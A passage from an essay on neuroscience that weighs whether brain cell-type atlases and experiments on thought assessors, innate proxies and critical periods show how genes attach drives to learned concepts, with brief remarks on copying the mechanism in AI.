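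This surprised researchers. Hongkui Zeng, who helped lead the first atlas, told The Scientist that her team had expected other regions to resemble the cortex (*A Cell-by-Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*). Many neuroscientists had also expected the cortex to be very diverse, since it handles the most complicated thinking. In 2004, Richard Masland estimated that it might contain up to 1,000 cell types. The atlases instead showed that different areas of the cortex mostly share the same types, in somewhat different proportions.

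### The argument from scaling

In the unreviewed preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use Byrnes's division between learning and steering subsystems to explain this contrast. They think evolution enlarges a learning region by adding copies of a standard module, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding layers. But a steering region, in their view, needs specialized neurons for each of the many unrelated problems it has to handle.

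They express this as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵃ

Here c is a constant, and the exponent a determines how fast the number of types rises with the number of neurons. A region with four times as many neurons has twice as many types if a is 0.5, and eight times as many if a is 1.5. Chen and Macosko propose that a is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions, but they don't give the fitted values in their text, so 0.5 and 1.5 are only examples.

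This comparison is between regions of the mouse brain, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a region grows over evolutionary time. Chen and Macosko cite other evidence on that question. The cortex of our ancestors doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's within about 6 million years, mainly because the cells that produce its neurons divided more. Learning regions have also kept similar numbers of cell types during evolution, whereas new types have appeared fairly recently in the midbrain.

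I find the claim about exponents less convincing than the basic contrast. If larger steering regions contain more small structures, each with its own types, the number of types should rise roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. An exponent above 1 requires larger regions to also have more types per neuron, and it could change if anatomists drew the borders differently or if the atlas missed rare types in small regions. The argument about drives depends only on a typical steering region having many more types for its size than the cortex does.

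Marblestone relies on the same contrast. When Patel asked him why each reward would need its own type of cell, he answered that innate circuits have to connect without learning. A neuron that detects skittering shapes must connect to the neurons that make the animal flinch, not to the ones that respond to salt. Genes can arrange this by giving each kind of neuron its own surface proteins, so that a synapse forms only when the right two kinds meet. The cortex needs fewer such proteins because experience adjusts its connections.

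The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault sympathised with Patel's question in an essay quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, writing that he had long thought of cell types as an "implementation detail". Marblestone himself allowed that evolution might find another way to write special wiring rules. If it does, the number of cell types could underestimate how much innate wiring there is.

These arguments don't come from independent groups. Chen and Macosko both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, which supplies the type counts for their preprint. They also thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. Marblestone cites the same atlas in Asterisk. But Yao and colleagues also found more types in the lower part of the brain in a separate set of cells, so the contrast itself doesn't depend on one team.

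### What happens when researchers stimulate particular cells

The variety of neurons would be more informative if particular neurons produced particular drives. Chen and Macosko list experiments on rodents in which stimulating a specific group of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea, the feeling of needing air, or something like the experience of social isolation. The cells for nausea are in the area postrema, and those for isolation are dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe. Both structures are in the brainstem.

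These experiments are the best available evidence that at least some cell types correspond to drives. They are much stronger evidence than finding that a cell type exists, because the researchers caused the behaviour by activating the cells. So far they cover only a few drives, including one that matters for social life, and most concern the state of the body.

Some of the examples also provide little evidence about cell types in the steering subsystem. The study behind the "feeling of needing air" example examined sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, which carry signals from the lungs and other organs to the brainstem. These neurons show that the body has specific innate sensors, which nobody in this debate disputes.

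The evidence from humans is more dramatic but weaker. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt despair, shame or déjà vu, or became extremely generous, after stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. These are case reports on one or a few patients, in whom doctors had implanted electrodes to treat or investigate a disease. One of the papers, on "reckless generosity" in Parkinson's disease, is about dopamine, so it may be better evidence of a general change in motivation than of a specific drive to give.

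An electrode also affects many types of neurons near its tip, as well as fibres passing by, so it can't show that one cell type is responsible. If a patient feels ashamed when a doctor switches on the current, there might be an innate circuit for shame at that spot. Or the current might produce a general bad feeling that the patient interprets as shame, using a concept learned over decades. The stimulation that caused déjà vu was near the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, so it probably acted on memory.

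To distinguish these explanations, doctors would have to stimulate the same spot in many patients without telling them when the current was on. If nearly all of them reported shame, and patients stimulated a few millimetres away reported fear or sadness, an innate circuit for shame would become much more plausible.

### Why a cell type is not a drive

The first problem with counting drives by counting cell types is that the number of types depends on the threshold for separating them. Yao and colleagues' classification of the mouse brain has 34, 338, 1,201 or 5,322 types, depending on the level. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* describes another map of the whole mouse brain with only 308 types, 262 of them neuronal.

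Yao and colleagues held back some of their cells and used a classifier to assign them to groups. At the finest level, it assigned 87 per cent of the cells in a typical group to their original group. With the 338 broader groups, this rose to 98 per cent. So the finest divisions aren't arbitrary, but the boundaries between some of them are blurred.

A stricter threshold would lower the count everywhere, and it might also change the contrast between regions. Yao and colleagues report that the many types in the lower part of the brain are closely related to one another, while the fewer types in the upper part differ a lot. If so, merging similar types would shrink the lower part's lead. However, Chen and Macosko describe the types in the hypothalamus and brainstem as highly distinct. Langlieb and colleagues' atlas gives this view some support, because it required every type to differ from its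 neighbours by at least three genes. The most useful check would be to count types in each region at several thresholds and see how much of the contrast remains.

The second problem is that the steering subsystem does much besides motivation. Chen and Macosko's example of its complexity is swallowing. A circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while accounting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. This may well need many types of neuron, but none of them has to make the animal want anything. Chen and Macosko think there are hundreds of such built-in patterns of behaviour.

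Similarly, the retina contains dozens of distinct types of neuron, many with a known task such as detecting upward motion, but it has no drives. This supports the idea that distinct types often have distinct jobs, although those jobs can be purely sensory.

Third, neurons may differ because of where they formed in the embryo. Yao and colleagues found that transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, were the best guide to how types are related. Many of these proteins help divide the embryo into regions. In the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, for example, hindbrain neurons still have active Hox genes, which mark positions along the body. Two neurons that do the same thing could therefore count as different types because they formed in different places.

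Developmental history probably doesn't explain all the diversity, though. Langlieb and colleagues looked for the smallest set of genes that could distinguish the types. The odds of being in this set were 2.5 times as high for transcription factors as for other genes, and 5.8 times as high for neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals. If the types differed only in where they formed, we wouldn't expect the signals they send to distinguish them so well.

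Even if we knew which cell types served motivation, they wouldn't match drives one to one. Thirst involves at least two populations of neurons, one that produces it and one that suppresses it. One signal can also act on many cell types. Hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, a hormone that some weight-loss drugs imitate, and together they affect aversion to addictive drugs, the pleasure of taking them, and relapse.

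In one part of the mouse hypothalamus, researchers recorded the activity of hundreds of neurons in 11 behavioural states, then checked which genes each neuron expressed. Combinations of genes helped predict how a neuron would respond, so its type mattered. But several types responded alike, and the region seemed to represent each state with a mixture of types. The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* describes a related difficulty elsewhere in the brain, where many neurons respond to several things at once and change their responses with context.

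Simple counts of dopamine neuron types can be misleading. Langlieb and colleagues found 13 types in the whole mouse brain, while the fruit fly has about 20. The two counts use different criteria and don't show that flies have a richer set of rewards than mice.

We can roughly estimate how much these problems matter. Suppose 3,000 types belong to the steering subsystem. Between a tenth and a half of them might concern motivation, and a drive might use anywhere from 3 to 30 types. With 300 relevant types and 30 per drive, there would be 10 drives. With 1,500 relevant types and 3 per drive, there would be 500. These inputs are all guesses, but they show that even if the atlases are right about the cells, we could be almost as uncertain about drives as before.

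I think the atlases make one version of the simple view less likely, the one in which the steering subsystem contains little more than a few crude rewards. Its large variety of neurons would then need some other explanation, and breathing, swallowing and embryonic history may not be enough. But the atlases don't show that the variety comes from social drives. Chen and Macosko say that compassion, social bonding and curiosity are also innate drives in the steering subsystem, and counting cell types can't test that claim.

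### How much information the wiring would take

A brain with thousands of cell types sounds as though it would need a large part of the genome. The list of connections between types is surprisingly short, however. Suppose there are 5,000 types and the genome has to specify ten partners for each. Picking one partner out of 5,000 takes log₂(5,000), or about 12.3 bits, so the whole list takes

5,000 × 10 × 12.3 ≈ 615,000 bits, or about 77 kilobytes.

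This is about a ten-thousandth of the genome. It is much shorter than Zador's list of connections because it lists cell types instead of individual neurons, so even a million neurons of one type would share the same ten entries.

Ten partners is an arbitrary number, and it may be too low. The list stays manageable under much more generous assumptions:

| What the genome has to specify for 5,000 types | Size |
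|---|---|
| Ten partners for each type | 77 KB |
| A hundred partners for each type, with one of 16 connection strengths | 1.0 MB |
| Whether each type connects to each other type, yes or no | 3.1 MB |
| One of 16 connection strengths for every possible pair | 12.5 MB |

The genome also has to make the types different. Yao and colleagues identified 8,460 genes whose activity differs between types. A table of whether each of these genes is on or off in each type would take 5,000 × 8,460 bits, or about 5.3 megabytes. The real specification is probably shorter, because related types use many of the same genes. Langlieb and colleagues could distinguish 93 per cent of their types by a small combination of genes, with a median of three genes per combination.

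These tables leave out the information an embryo needs to build the connections, such as how to guide a growing nerve fibre to the right region before it can recognise a partner. But the 25 megabytes estimated earlier for brain-related functional DNA come to 5 kilobytes, or 40,000 bits, per cell type. Listing ten partners takes only 123 bits, so building the connections could take about 300 times as much information as listing them and still fit.

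So the genome's small size is compatible with the variety of cell types. This removes an objection to the view that there are thousands of specific rules, but it isn't evidence for that view.

The list of ten partners per cell type would fill about 1,900 lines of code at 40 bytes per line. To copy the circuits, someone would still need to know what the neurons compute and how strongly they influence each other.

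### Experiments that could count drives

Researchers could learn much more by activating one type of neuron at a time. Langlieb and colleagues found small gene combinations that genetic tools can use to target a chosen type in a living mouse. Researchers could then give the mouse one lever that switches those neurons on and another that switches them off. The neurons' activity is probably rewarding if the mouse works to turn them on, and probably unpleasant if it works to turn them off. Neurons that only move the tongue should have little effect on which lever the mouse prefers.

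Researchers would need to activate each cell type under different conditions, since an animal might seek activation of its hunger neurons when food is nearby and avoid it when there is none. They would also have to silence each type to check whether the drive disappears. Types that had the same effects in all these tests could count as parts of one drive. The number of drives would then depend on what the neurons do, not on where someone chose to stop splitting cells into groups.

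Testing single types would miss drives that need several types to be active together. With 3,000 types there are about 4.5 million possible pairs, far too many to test. A connectome, a map of all the connections in a brain, could narrow these down if it also included each neuron's type. Researchers could follow the connections from an innate detector, such as the one for faces in the superior colliculus, to the neurons that send reward signals. Two detectors with separate routes to reward would suggest two drives, while detectors that feed into the same small circuit might belong to one.

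Researchers would also have to find out which of these connections are innate. One way is to map the connections in several mice, including some that grew up without the relevant experience. If mice that have never met another mouse still have the same route from a touch detector to a reward signal, genes probably specify it. Researchers could then look for the shortest set of wiring rules that reproduces all the shared connections. Its length would estimate the description length of the steering subsystem's wiring.

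Marblestone suggested to Patel that an easier first step would be to count the genes that distinguish the steering subsystem's cell types and that determine how those cells connect, and to measure how much of the genome these genes take up. This would replace the assumption that drives use 1 per cent of the functional DNA with something closer to a measurement, although many of the genes would also have other functions.

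Mapping rare cell types will be especially hard in people. Chen and Macosko point out that most types in the steering subsystem have very few cells, so even a large loss in a disease can go unnoticed. Researchers also can't activate human cell types one by one to see what each one makes a person want. They could look for human neurons that match mouse neurons with a known effect, which should work best for old drives such as thirst or the need for company. It may not work for guilt or a sense of fairness, because mice might not have those drives.

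## Whether genes can attach a drive to a learned concept

Guilt and a sense of fairness would be puzzling drives even if researchers found the neurons for them. Nobody is born knowing what a promise is, so a drive that makes a child feel bad about breaking one has to connect to a concept she learns later. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, raised this problem in an interview with Patel released on 25 November 2025 and excerpted in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

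Sutskever found it easy to see how evolution could produce a desire for food that smells good, because genes can connect a smell sensor to dopamine neurons. But no sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to infer what other people think from many pieces of information. He knew of no good hypothesis for how genes could make someone care about the result. He wondered whether evolution had picked out a fixed location in the cortex, an idea Turner had also considered, but rejected this because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop the usual regions in the remaining half.

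Sutskever assumed that social desires are innate and evolved quite recently, but both assumptions are open to doubt. Cannell thinks children learn to want status. And many monkeys live in groups with ranks, so if a drive for status is innate, it could be much older than our species. Still, anyone who believes in even a few innate social drives needs an answer to Sutskever's question.

### Predictors trained by innate reactions

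Byrnes's answer relies on predictors in the learning subsystem, which he calls thought assessors. Each learns to predict a different signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one for flinching or for tasting salt. Marblestone explained the idea to Patel with the example of a spider:

1. A small, dark shape skitters towards a toddler. An innate detector responds, a group of neurons in her hypothalamus or brainstem becomes active, and she flinches. None of this requires a concept of spiders.
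2. The flinch signal also reaches an assessor, perhaps in the amygdala. The assessor strengthens its connections from whichever neurons were active just before the flinch, so that it can predict the next one slightly earlier.
3. Meanwhile, her cortex learns what spiders are from pictures, stories and the word itself. The neurons that encode the concept are often active just before a flinch, so the assessor comes to depend on them.
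4. Years later, someone tells her there is a spider on her back. She sees nothing move, but the word activates the concept and the assessor predicts a flinch. Hardwired circuits in the steering subsystem receive the prediction and can make her shudder.

The assessor and the shudder circuit both develop in predictable places, so genes can connect them. The assessor receives signals from a large part of the cortex and learns which ones are useful, so genes don't need to specify which cortical neurons will encode "spider".

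A standard rule for training such a predictor is

change in weight = learning rate × (actual flinch − predicted flinch) × input activity,

where a weight is the strength of the connection from one input. Suppose the girl is in the kitchen 100 times, notices a spider on 10 of those occasions, and flinches on 6 of the 10. With enough repetition, the weight for "spider" settles near 0.6 and the weight for "kitchen" near zero, since the kitchen alone never leads to a flinch. But suppose her brother also shrieks every time there is a spider. The rule can't tell the two inputs apart, so if both weights start at zero, each ends up near 0.3. His shriek alone would then make the assessor predict a flinch half as strongly as the spider and the shriek together.

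The same rule seems to make the fear disappear too easily. If the girl reads about spiders at school and never flinches, each lesson should reduce the weight for "spider". Byrnes avoids this by proposing that the steering subsystem corrects the assessor only when its own senses provide clear evidence. Otherwise it sends the assessor's prediction back as if it had been correct, so the error is zero and the weight doesn't change. This would explain how a fear can last for years without any real danger. It also makes the theory harder to test, because both lasting and fading fears fit it unless someone specifies when the steering subsystem corrects the assessor.

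An experiment on rats supports part of the account. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to expect an unpleasant squirt of extremely salty water when a particular lever appeared, and the rats learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to produce a salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before tasting any salt in that state. A rat that had only learned "this lever is bad" should have kept away. Byrnes proposes that an assessor predicted the taste of salt from the lever, and an innate rule made that prediction attractive because the body needed salt. However, a lever is much easier to learn about than social standing, and the rats might have used a general model of their surroundings to work out that the lever led to something they now needed.

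In a social example, Marblestone felt embarrassed when he imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening to the interview and objecting to how he had described LeCun's models. Podcasts are too recent for humans to have evolved a specific response to them. On Byrnes's account, Marblestone has an assessor that learned to predict shame from earlier, simpler situations in which some innate cue had triggered it.

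Marblestone said that the steering subsystem could use "some innate heuristics of social status", but he didn't specify them. They might include responses to an angry face or a raised voice. A child could learn that her mother's disapproval often comes before these cues, then learn the same about a teacher's disapproval, and eventually feel ashamed when she imagines an expert disapproving of her. This would explain a fear of disapproval better than a desire for the admiration of people one will never meet. Thought assessors could therefore plausibly explain how a drive spreads from a cue to a concept, but the cue hasn't yet been identified.

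### Crude detectors that select a concept

Cannell proposed a similar mechanism in the comments on Turner's post *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, which argued that genes can't point to learned concepts. In Cannell's version, the genome builds a proxy, a simple innate detector whose output correlates with a concept the cortex will later learn.

Sexual attraction is one of his main examples. The innate detectors for body shape and symmetry are crude, and the cortex develops a much better representation of attractive people. The detectors and the representation tend to be active at the same time, and this correlation lets the innate circuits identify the right cortical neurons and connect to them. These neurons then gradually take over from the detectors. He models this process on filial imprinting, in which a chick learns to follow its parents.

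The proxy only has to match the right concept better than it matches the others the cortex has formed by then. Picking one of a million candidates takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, so in principle a proxy could carry far less information than the concept it selects. Building the detector would take more than 20 bits, but it could still be much simpler than a complete definition of an attractive person.

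One proxy can also depend on another. Cannell suggested that jealousy develops in two steps. First, attraction focuses attention on a particular person. Then innate detectors for smiles, eye gaze, laughter and touch help pick out the idea that this person is attracted to somebody else. Cannell thought this explained why people often get angry at objects but rarely jealous of them, since jealousy requires more cues to occur together. He also explained sexual responses to drawings as errors of a crude detector. These explanations are reasonable, but he devised them after the fact, and with enough freedom to choose proxies, one could explain almost any pattern of errors.

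Turner asked what exactly the proxies could be. He couldn't think of one that would reliably pick out the idea of being cheated and explain why people care so much about punishing cheaters. An innate circuit might detect the body's own anger, for example, but something must first make a person angry about being cheated. He also objected that the usual examples of imprinting depend on things an animal can sense directly, and he had never said that genes couldn't access those.

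Another commenter pointed out that a proxy could work in two ways. It could help the brain find a learned concept and connect an innate drive to it, as Cannell believes. Or it could trigger a reward from which the brain learns useful concepts and preferences, as shard theory proposes. The commenter suspected that both happen. Turner and Pope were mostly exploring the second possibility, which doesn't require finding a learned concept for a drive.

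If Nora's smile merely provides a reward, the woman who cares about Nora learns to do things that make Nora smile. But if smiles help attach an innate drive to the woman's concept of Nora's happiness, imagining Nora happy could be rewarding in itself, even if she never sees Nora smile again. Byrnes's assessors are compatible with both possibilities, because the steering subsystem can reward a person for a thought as well as for an event.

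### Bodily signals and stored examples

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit offered another alternative in a review of Turner's post, which he thought had confused many readers. He pointed out that organisms were finding food and avoiding danger long before animals had a cortex, and that even organisms without neurons do so. Evolution had therefore already produced systems for controlling hunger, mating and fear, and could connect the newer learning parts of the brain to them.

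Kulveit thinks the connection runs through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Suppose a man sees a lion. The older systems release chemicals that make his heart race, and his cortex receives this as one more sensation to predict. It learns that lions and a racing heart go together, so its concept of a lion comes to include the bodily reaction. If the genome also fixes which bodily states are acceptable, such as not being hungry or terrified, he can plan to avoid lions without any gene having located his concept of a lion. Kulveit said anyone could check this by thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their own body responds.

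Turner agreed that his post should have discussed this, but asked whether anyone knew that it gave genes access to abstract concepts. He also didn't see how bodily signals would make it easier to produce love for one's family. Kulveit's self-test shows that a thought can set off an innate reaction, but not how much the genome determines which thoughts do so, since someone who had learned to fear harmless people in uniform could feel the same response. And as with Byrnes's account, something must first trigger the bodily reaction. It's easy to see why a lion's roar would make the heart race, but less clear what would first make the body react to unfairness.

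Another commenter suggested that genes could define a concept by examples. In a deliberately silly illustration, the genome stores ten pictures of trees, and the developed brain searches for the neuron that responds most strongly to all ten. The commenter thought genes could store compressed clues rather than literal pictures. The clues for death might be that it follows severe illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. The resulting concept could vary between cultures and include a belief in ghosts, as long as people still understood that a dead lion can't kill them.

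Turner accepted that such a genome might exist in theory, but thought the scheme would almost certainly fail in practice, as many plausible ideas for aligning AI do. He also thought that genes have no obvious way to detect the clues, severe illness and an inability to act, which is the same problem they have with the concept itself. A further reply argued that children often have to learn that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, whereas an innate aversion should appear as soon as they grasp the idea. The commenter conceded that people might fear death only because they fear pain or losing what they value.

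The clues for death look too abstract, but genes can do what the tree example describes if the pictures are simple enough. An innate detector for three dark blobs is in effect a very crude stored picture of a face, and a picture of 10 by 10 black and white squares takes only 100 bits. The brain doesn't need to replay the picture to search for matching neurons, because the child sees plenty of faces that trigger the detector. In practice, the proposal then works much like Cannell's.

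The developing brain can produce some of its own examples. Ge and colleagues (2021) found that, shortly before young mice open their eyes, waves of activity cross the retina in a pattern resembling what the mice will see when they move forward. The waves help prepare the visual system to detect motion. This shows that genes can provide training data as well as learning rules, though such a learning bias is far from a stored example of death.

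### What newborns look at

Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) tested the idea of a crude face detector on babies less than about an hour old, who had had almost no chance to learn. They slowly moved simple patterns in front of the babies and measured how far the babies turned their eyes and heads to follow them. The babies followed a face-like pattern further than one with the same features scrambled.

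Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested which features matter by showing newborns dark shapes on a light background, arranged like eyes and a mouth. The babies preferred the upright arrangement to the upside-down one. This preference disappeared when the shapes were light and the background dark, but returned when the researchers put a dark spot inside each light shape. This suggests that the detector responds to something like dark eyes on lighter skin, or dark pupils in white eyes.

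The detector may not be specific to faces. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004) found that newborns shown photographs did not prefer a normal face to a scrambled one with most of its features in the upper half. A general preference for top-heavy patterns might therefore be enough to make babies look at faces. Such a detector would also respond to other top-heavy objects, but a newborn spends much of her time close to the people who care for her, so many of the top-heavy patterns she sees are probably faces.

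These experiments are good evidence that a very simple innate cue can draw a child's attention to something important long before she has a concept of it. They don't show that looking at a face is rewarding. A baby's brain could direct her eyes towards faces and so give her cortex more practice with them, while the drive to seek people out might come from being fed and held. One commenter on Turner's post described a similar theory, in which people are born paying extra attention to the shapes of snakes and spiders and so learn to fear them more easily.

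An innate cue also isn't enough to build the concept. Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2017) raised three monkeys without letting them see faces. The monkeys didn't develop the cortical patches that normally respond to faces, and they looked more at hands than at faces. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that monkeys prefer faces the first time they see them, although differences in age and upbringing might explain the conflict. Either way, a genetically fixed connection to the usual location of a face patch would have been useless in these three monkeys.

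### How people recognise siblings

Turner lists whether someone is thinking about family among the things genes can't detect. The evidence on siblings most directly tests whether genes can still influence feelings about family.

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007) looked for cues a child could use to identify her siblings. A child who sees her mother caring for a newborn has strong evidence that the baby is her brother or sister. A younger child can't have seen her older siblings as newborns, so the next best cue is how many years they lived together while growing up.

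The researchers asked about 600 people about their childhoods and their siblings. To measure altruism, they asked how many favours participants did for a sibling and whether they would donate a kidney. They also measured participants' disgust at the idea of sex with the sibling, and how wrong participants considered incest between other siblings. They then checked which cues predicted the answers.

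Among people who hadn't seen their mother care for their sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more altruistic toward the sibling and more averse to sex with them. Among people who had seen this, altruism and sexual aversion were high even after living together only briefly, and the number of years made little difference. This pattern is hard to explain by familiarity alone, which should have made the number of years matter in both groups.

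Unrelated children raised together can apparently develop some of the sexual aversion that siblings feel, even when they know they aren't siblings. In a form of marriage once common in Taiwan, a family adopted a young girl, raised her with their son, and later married the two. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who first met as adults.

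This evidence is correlational. The survey relied on people's memories of childhood, and someone who saw a sibling as a newborn was older and may have had to look after the baby. Parents also tell children whom to help. In Taiwan, a family's poor treatment of an adopted girl might have affected her marriage, although Wolf considered and rejected such explanations. Still, the two cues lead to an unusual prediction, and it seems more likely than not that genes affect how people feel about those they grew up with.

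The first cue is also more complicated than a pattern of dark blobs. A child can't notice that her mother is caring for a newborn until she has learned to recognise her mother. The innate machinery must therefore use at least one learned representation, which it may have identified through simpler cues such as voice, smell and being fed. If so, some innate drives do rely on proxies that build on each other, as in Cannell's account of jealousy.

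One commenter proposed that genes could specify a circuit that stores the face a child sees most often in early life, or the faces of people with a familiar smell, and connects these to reward. Turner said he could easily believe this, but doubted that such a circuit would locate the concept of family. A circuit could make someone care more about a particular person without detecting thoughts about families in general. Turner could raise the same objection to the survey.

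### Which concepts genes can probably reach

Part of this disagreement is about words. Richard Ngo commented that people might differ on whether a given method is roundabout or specifies something directly. None of these proposals contradicts Turner's claim that genes can't hardwire a detector for thoughts of death, because in each of them the final connection is learned. But they weaken his inference that innate drives must be simple. A drive can begin with a simple cue and come to respond to an abstract thought, and its innate rules for what to do with that thought could be elaborate.

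Whether genes can influence feelings about a concept in this way probably depends on whether the concept has an early cue that meets two conditions. A child's senses, or an earlier proxy, must be able to detect the cue, and it must occur with the right concept more reliably than with similar ones. The following table applies these two conditions to some of the examples.

| Concept | Possible early cue | Likely mistake |
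|---|---|---|
| A sibling | The mother caring for a newborn, or years in the same home | An unrelated child raised in the same home |
| A spider | A small, dark shape moving fast | A dead leaf in the wind |
| An attractive person | Body shape and symmetry | A drawing |
| Other people's disapproval | An angry face or a raised voice | Shouting that has nothing to do with the child |
| Death | Nothing simple; perhaps pain or a body that doesn't move | Sleep |
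| A sunk cost | None known | |

The first row has the best evidence, and the cues for disapproval and death are guesses. Turner's argument seems strongest for the bottom row. Nothing a child sees or hears marks a sunk cost, so the sunk-cost bias is probably a side effect of how people learn and plan. Social standing is an intermediate case, since there may be good cues for being threatened or ignored but much poorer ones for having a reputation among strangers.

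Another commenter suggested judging genes' access to a concept by its results. On this view, if a genetic variant changed only how people feel about power, genes would have fine control over that concept, however indirect the mechanism. This could be a useful test, but most variants have small effects, so it would be hard to show that one affects nothing else. Someone, evidently Pope, objected in a reply that the mechanism matters most to anyone who wants to influence an AI system in the same way.

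Byrnes has sketched how developers might copy the mechanism in an AI system. People would label moments in YouTube videos that show human flourishing, and a predictor would learn to recognise them from the system's internal activity. Developers would then reward the system for thoughts that activate the predictor. Byrnes called this a "lousy way" to do it, but said it had some chance of working if people gave it much more thought. The commenter who proposed the ten pictures of trees feared that a method that works in humans would fail in a far more capable system, because its concepts might be very different from ours.

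### Brain recordings that could test the predictors

Marblestone told Patel that it's hard to say exactly what the next experiment on Byrnes's theory would be, but the theory's claims about individual assessors do suggest some. Researchers could start with mice, which innately flee a dark shape that expands overhead.

Experimenters would play a tone before each appearance of the shape and record from neurons in the amygdala and striatum. If Byrnes is right, some of these neurons should at first become active when the animal escapes, and after many repetitions should respond to the tone. They should respond much less to a different tone that predicts a bitter taste. If all the neurons responded equally to both tones, they might carry only a general signal that something bad is coming. A single learned value could then explain the result without hundreds of separate assessors.

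Recordings alone couldn't show that the escape signal trains these neurons. Researchers could test this by playing a new tone and then activating the mouse's escape neurons, without showing it any shape. If the signal trains the matching assessor, the tone should come to activate that assessor and trigger escape. Silencing the signal from the escape neurons to the assessor during training should keep the assessor from learning to predict escape, even if the mouse still sees the shape.

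Silencing the innate detector after training could help distinguish Byrnes's account from Cannell's. Under both, the learned reaction to the tone should survive at first. Cannell expects the learned circuit to take over permanently, while in Byrnes's model the assessor still needs occasional corrections from the steering subsystem. If those corrections stop for a long time, the assessor's predictions should become less accurate as the mouse's surroundings change.

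The best test for abstract concepts would be in humans, because researchers can use words. Some patients with severe epilepsy already have electrodes in the amygdala for medical reasons. Researchers could show them the word "spider", a picture of a spider and a sentence that implies a spider without naming it, while recording single neurons and the startle reaction. A flinch predictor should respond to all three in patients who fear spiders, and much less in those who don't. It should also respond to anything else that makes a patient flinch, such as the sound of a dentist's drill. A neuron that responded to spiders equally strongly in both groups would more likely encode the concept of a spider.

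## Architecture, timing and critical periods

A proxy attaches a drive to the best match among the concepts a brain has formed so far, so the outcome depends on what the animal has already learned. Genes can influence this by affecting which brain regions receive which signals, when each region learns fastest, and what catches a newborn's attention. Evolution could therefore change what animals come to value without adding rules to their reward function.

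### Inputs, order and the start of a drive

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko argue that the content of a patch of cortex depends mostly on its inputs and on experience, because different patches have much the same types of cells. The genome lays out the main routes for those inputs. It also seems to adjust how each area learns, for instance by changing the proportions of its cell types.

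The inputs a brain region receives can affect what an animal grows attached to, as well as what it perceives. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes newborn spiny mice that smelled cinnamon or cumin and then preferred that smell for up to ten days. Chicks readily form similar preferences by sight. Suppose two species had the same innate reward for being near something familiar, but the region that stores memories of familiar things received signals from the nose in one and from the eyes in the other. The first species would grow attached to smells and the second to shapes.

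According to *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, the senses, cognitive functions and emotional traits have critical periods at different ages, and language may depend on the right relative timing of the critical periods for simpler functions.

The age at which a drive starts matters for a similar reason. By the time sex drive rises at puberty, a teenager can tell hundreds of people apart and knows which of them are her siblings, so sexual attraction has many detailed concepts to attach to. If it had started at age two, it would have had only a toddler's concepts. The starting age is arguably part of the reward function, so a list of human drives without starting ages would be incomplete. The same goes for Marblestone's training signals, which switch on at different stages.

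Some finches learn what a mate looks like long before the drive to mate appears. Their experience in the first days or weeks of life strongly influences which birds they court as adults, according to *The Influence of Early Experience Upon the Development of Social Behavior*. A shift in this early learning period could change which mates they prefer later.

### How a critical period opens and closes

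Much of what neuroscientists know about the timing of critical periods comes from the visual cortex, where signals from the two eyes compete for the same neurons. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in cats that keeping one eye closed during the critical period makes those neurons respond less to that eye and more to the open one. *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity* reports that the period begins in rodents about 20 days after birth, roughly a week after the eyes open, so seeing for the first time doesn't start it immediately.

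The critical period starts when a group of inhibitory neurons matures. These neurons, called parvalbumin cells after a protein they contain, release GABA, a chemical that quiets other neurons. A common explanation is that fast inhibition suppresses a circuit's background activity, so that differences between the two eyes' signals stand out.

Takao Hensch and colleagues tested the role of inhibition in mice without the gene *Gad65*, which helps to make GABA. When they closed one eye, the balance between the eyes didn't shift as it would in normal mice. It did shift once they gave the mice benzodiazepines, sedatives that strengthen GABA's effect. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reports that without such treatment, the loss of *Gad65* can delay the critical period permanently, and that early benzodiazepines can bring it forward in other animals. Researchers can therefore move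 the start of the critical period in both directions, which is strong evidence that inhibition controls it.

Later changes act as brakes. A mesh of proteins and sugars, the perineuronal net, forms around parvalbumin cells and limits further changes to the circuit. When researchers dissolved these nets in adult animals with an enzyme, closing one eye again shifted the balance between the two eyes. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists other brakes, including signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and Lynx1, a protein that affects the balance between excitation and inhibition. Removing these can also restore some of the circuit's early flexibility.

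This suggests that the genome doesn't need to store a date for each region. Without adding a new reward, it could make a critical period start earlier by making inhibitory cells mature sooner, or prolong it by delaying the nets.

### The innate pull towards hens

Filial imprinting, in which a young bird learns what to follow, shows how timing can affect an attachment. A chick usually imprints on its mother. Its genes give it a rough idea of where to look, but they can't specify her individual face and plumage.

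Researchers usually hatch chicks in the dark, show them an object for an hour or two when they are about a day old, and later let them choose between that object and another. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) reviews experiments with a rotating red box and a stuffed jungle fowl, a relative of the domestic hen. Some chicks were trained with the fowl, some with the box, and some saw only white light. Training with either object produced a preference for it compared with white light alone. In all three groups, including the one trained with the box, chicks tested after 24 hours liked the fowl more than chicks tested after two hours did.

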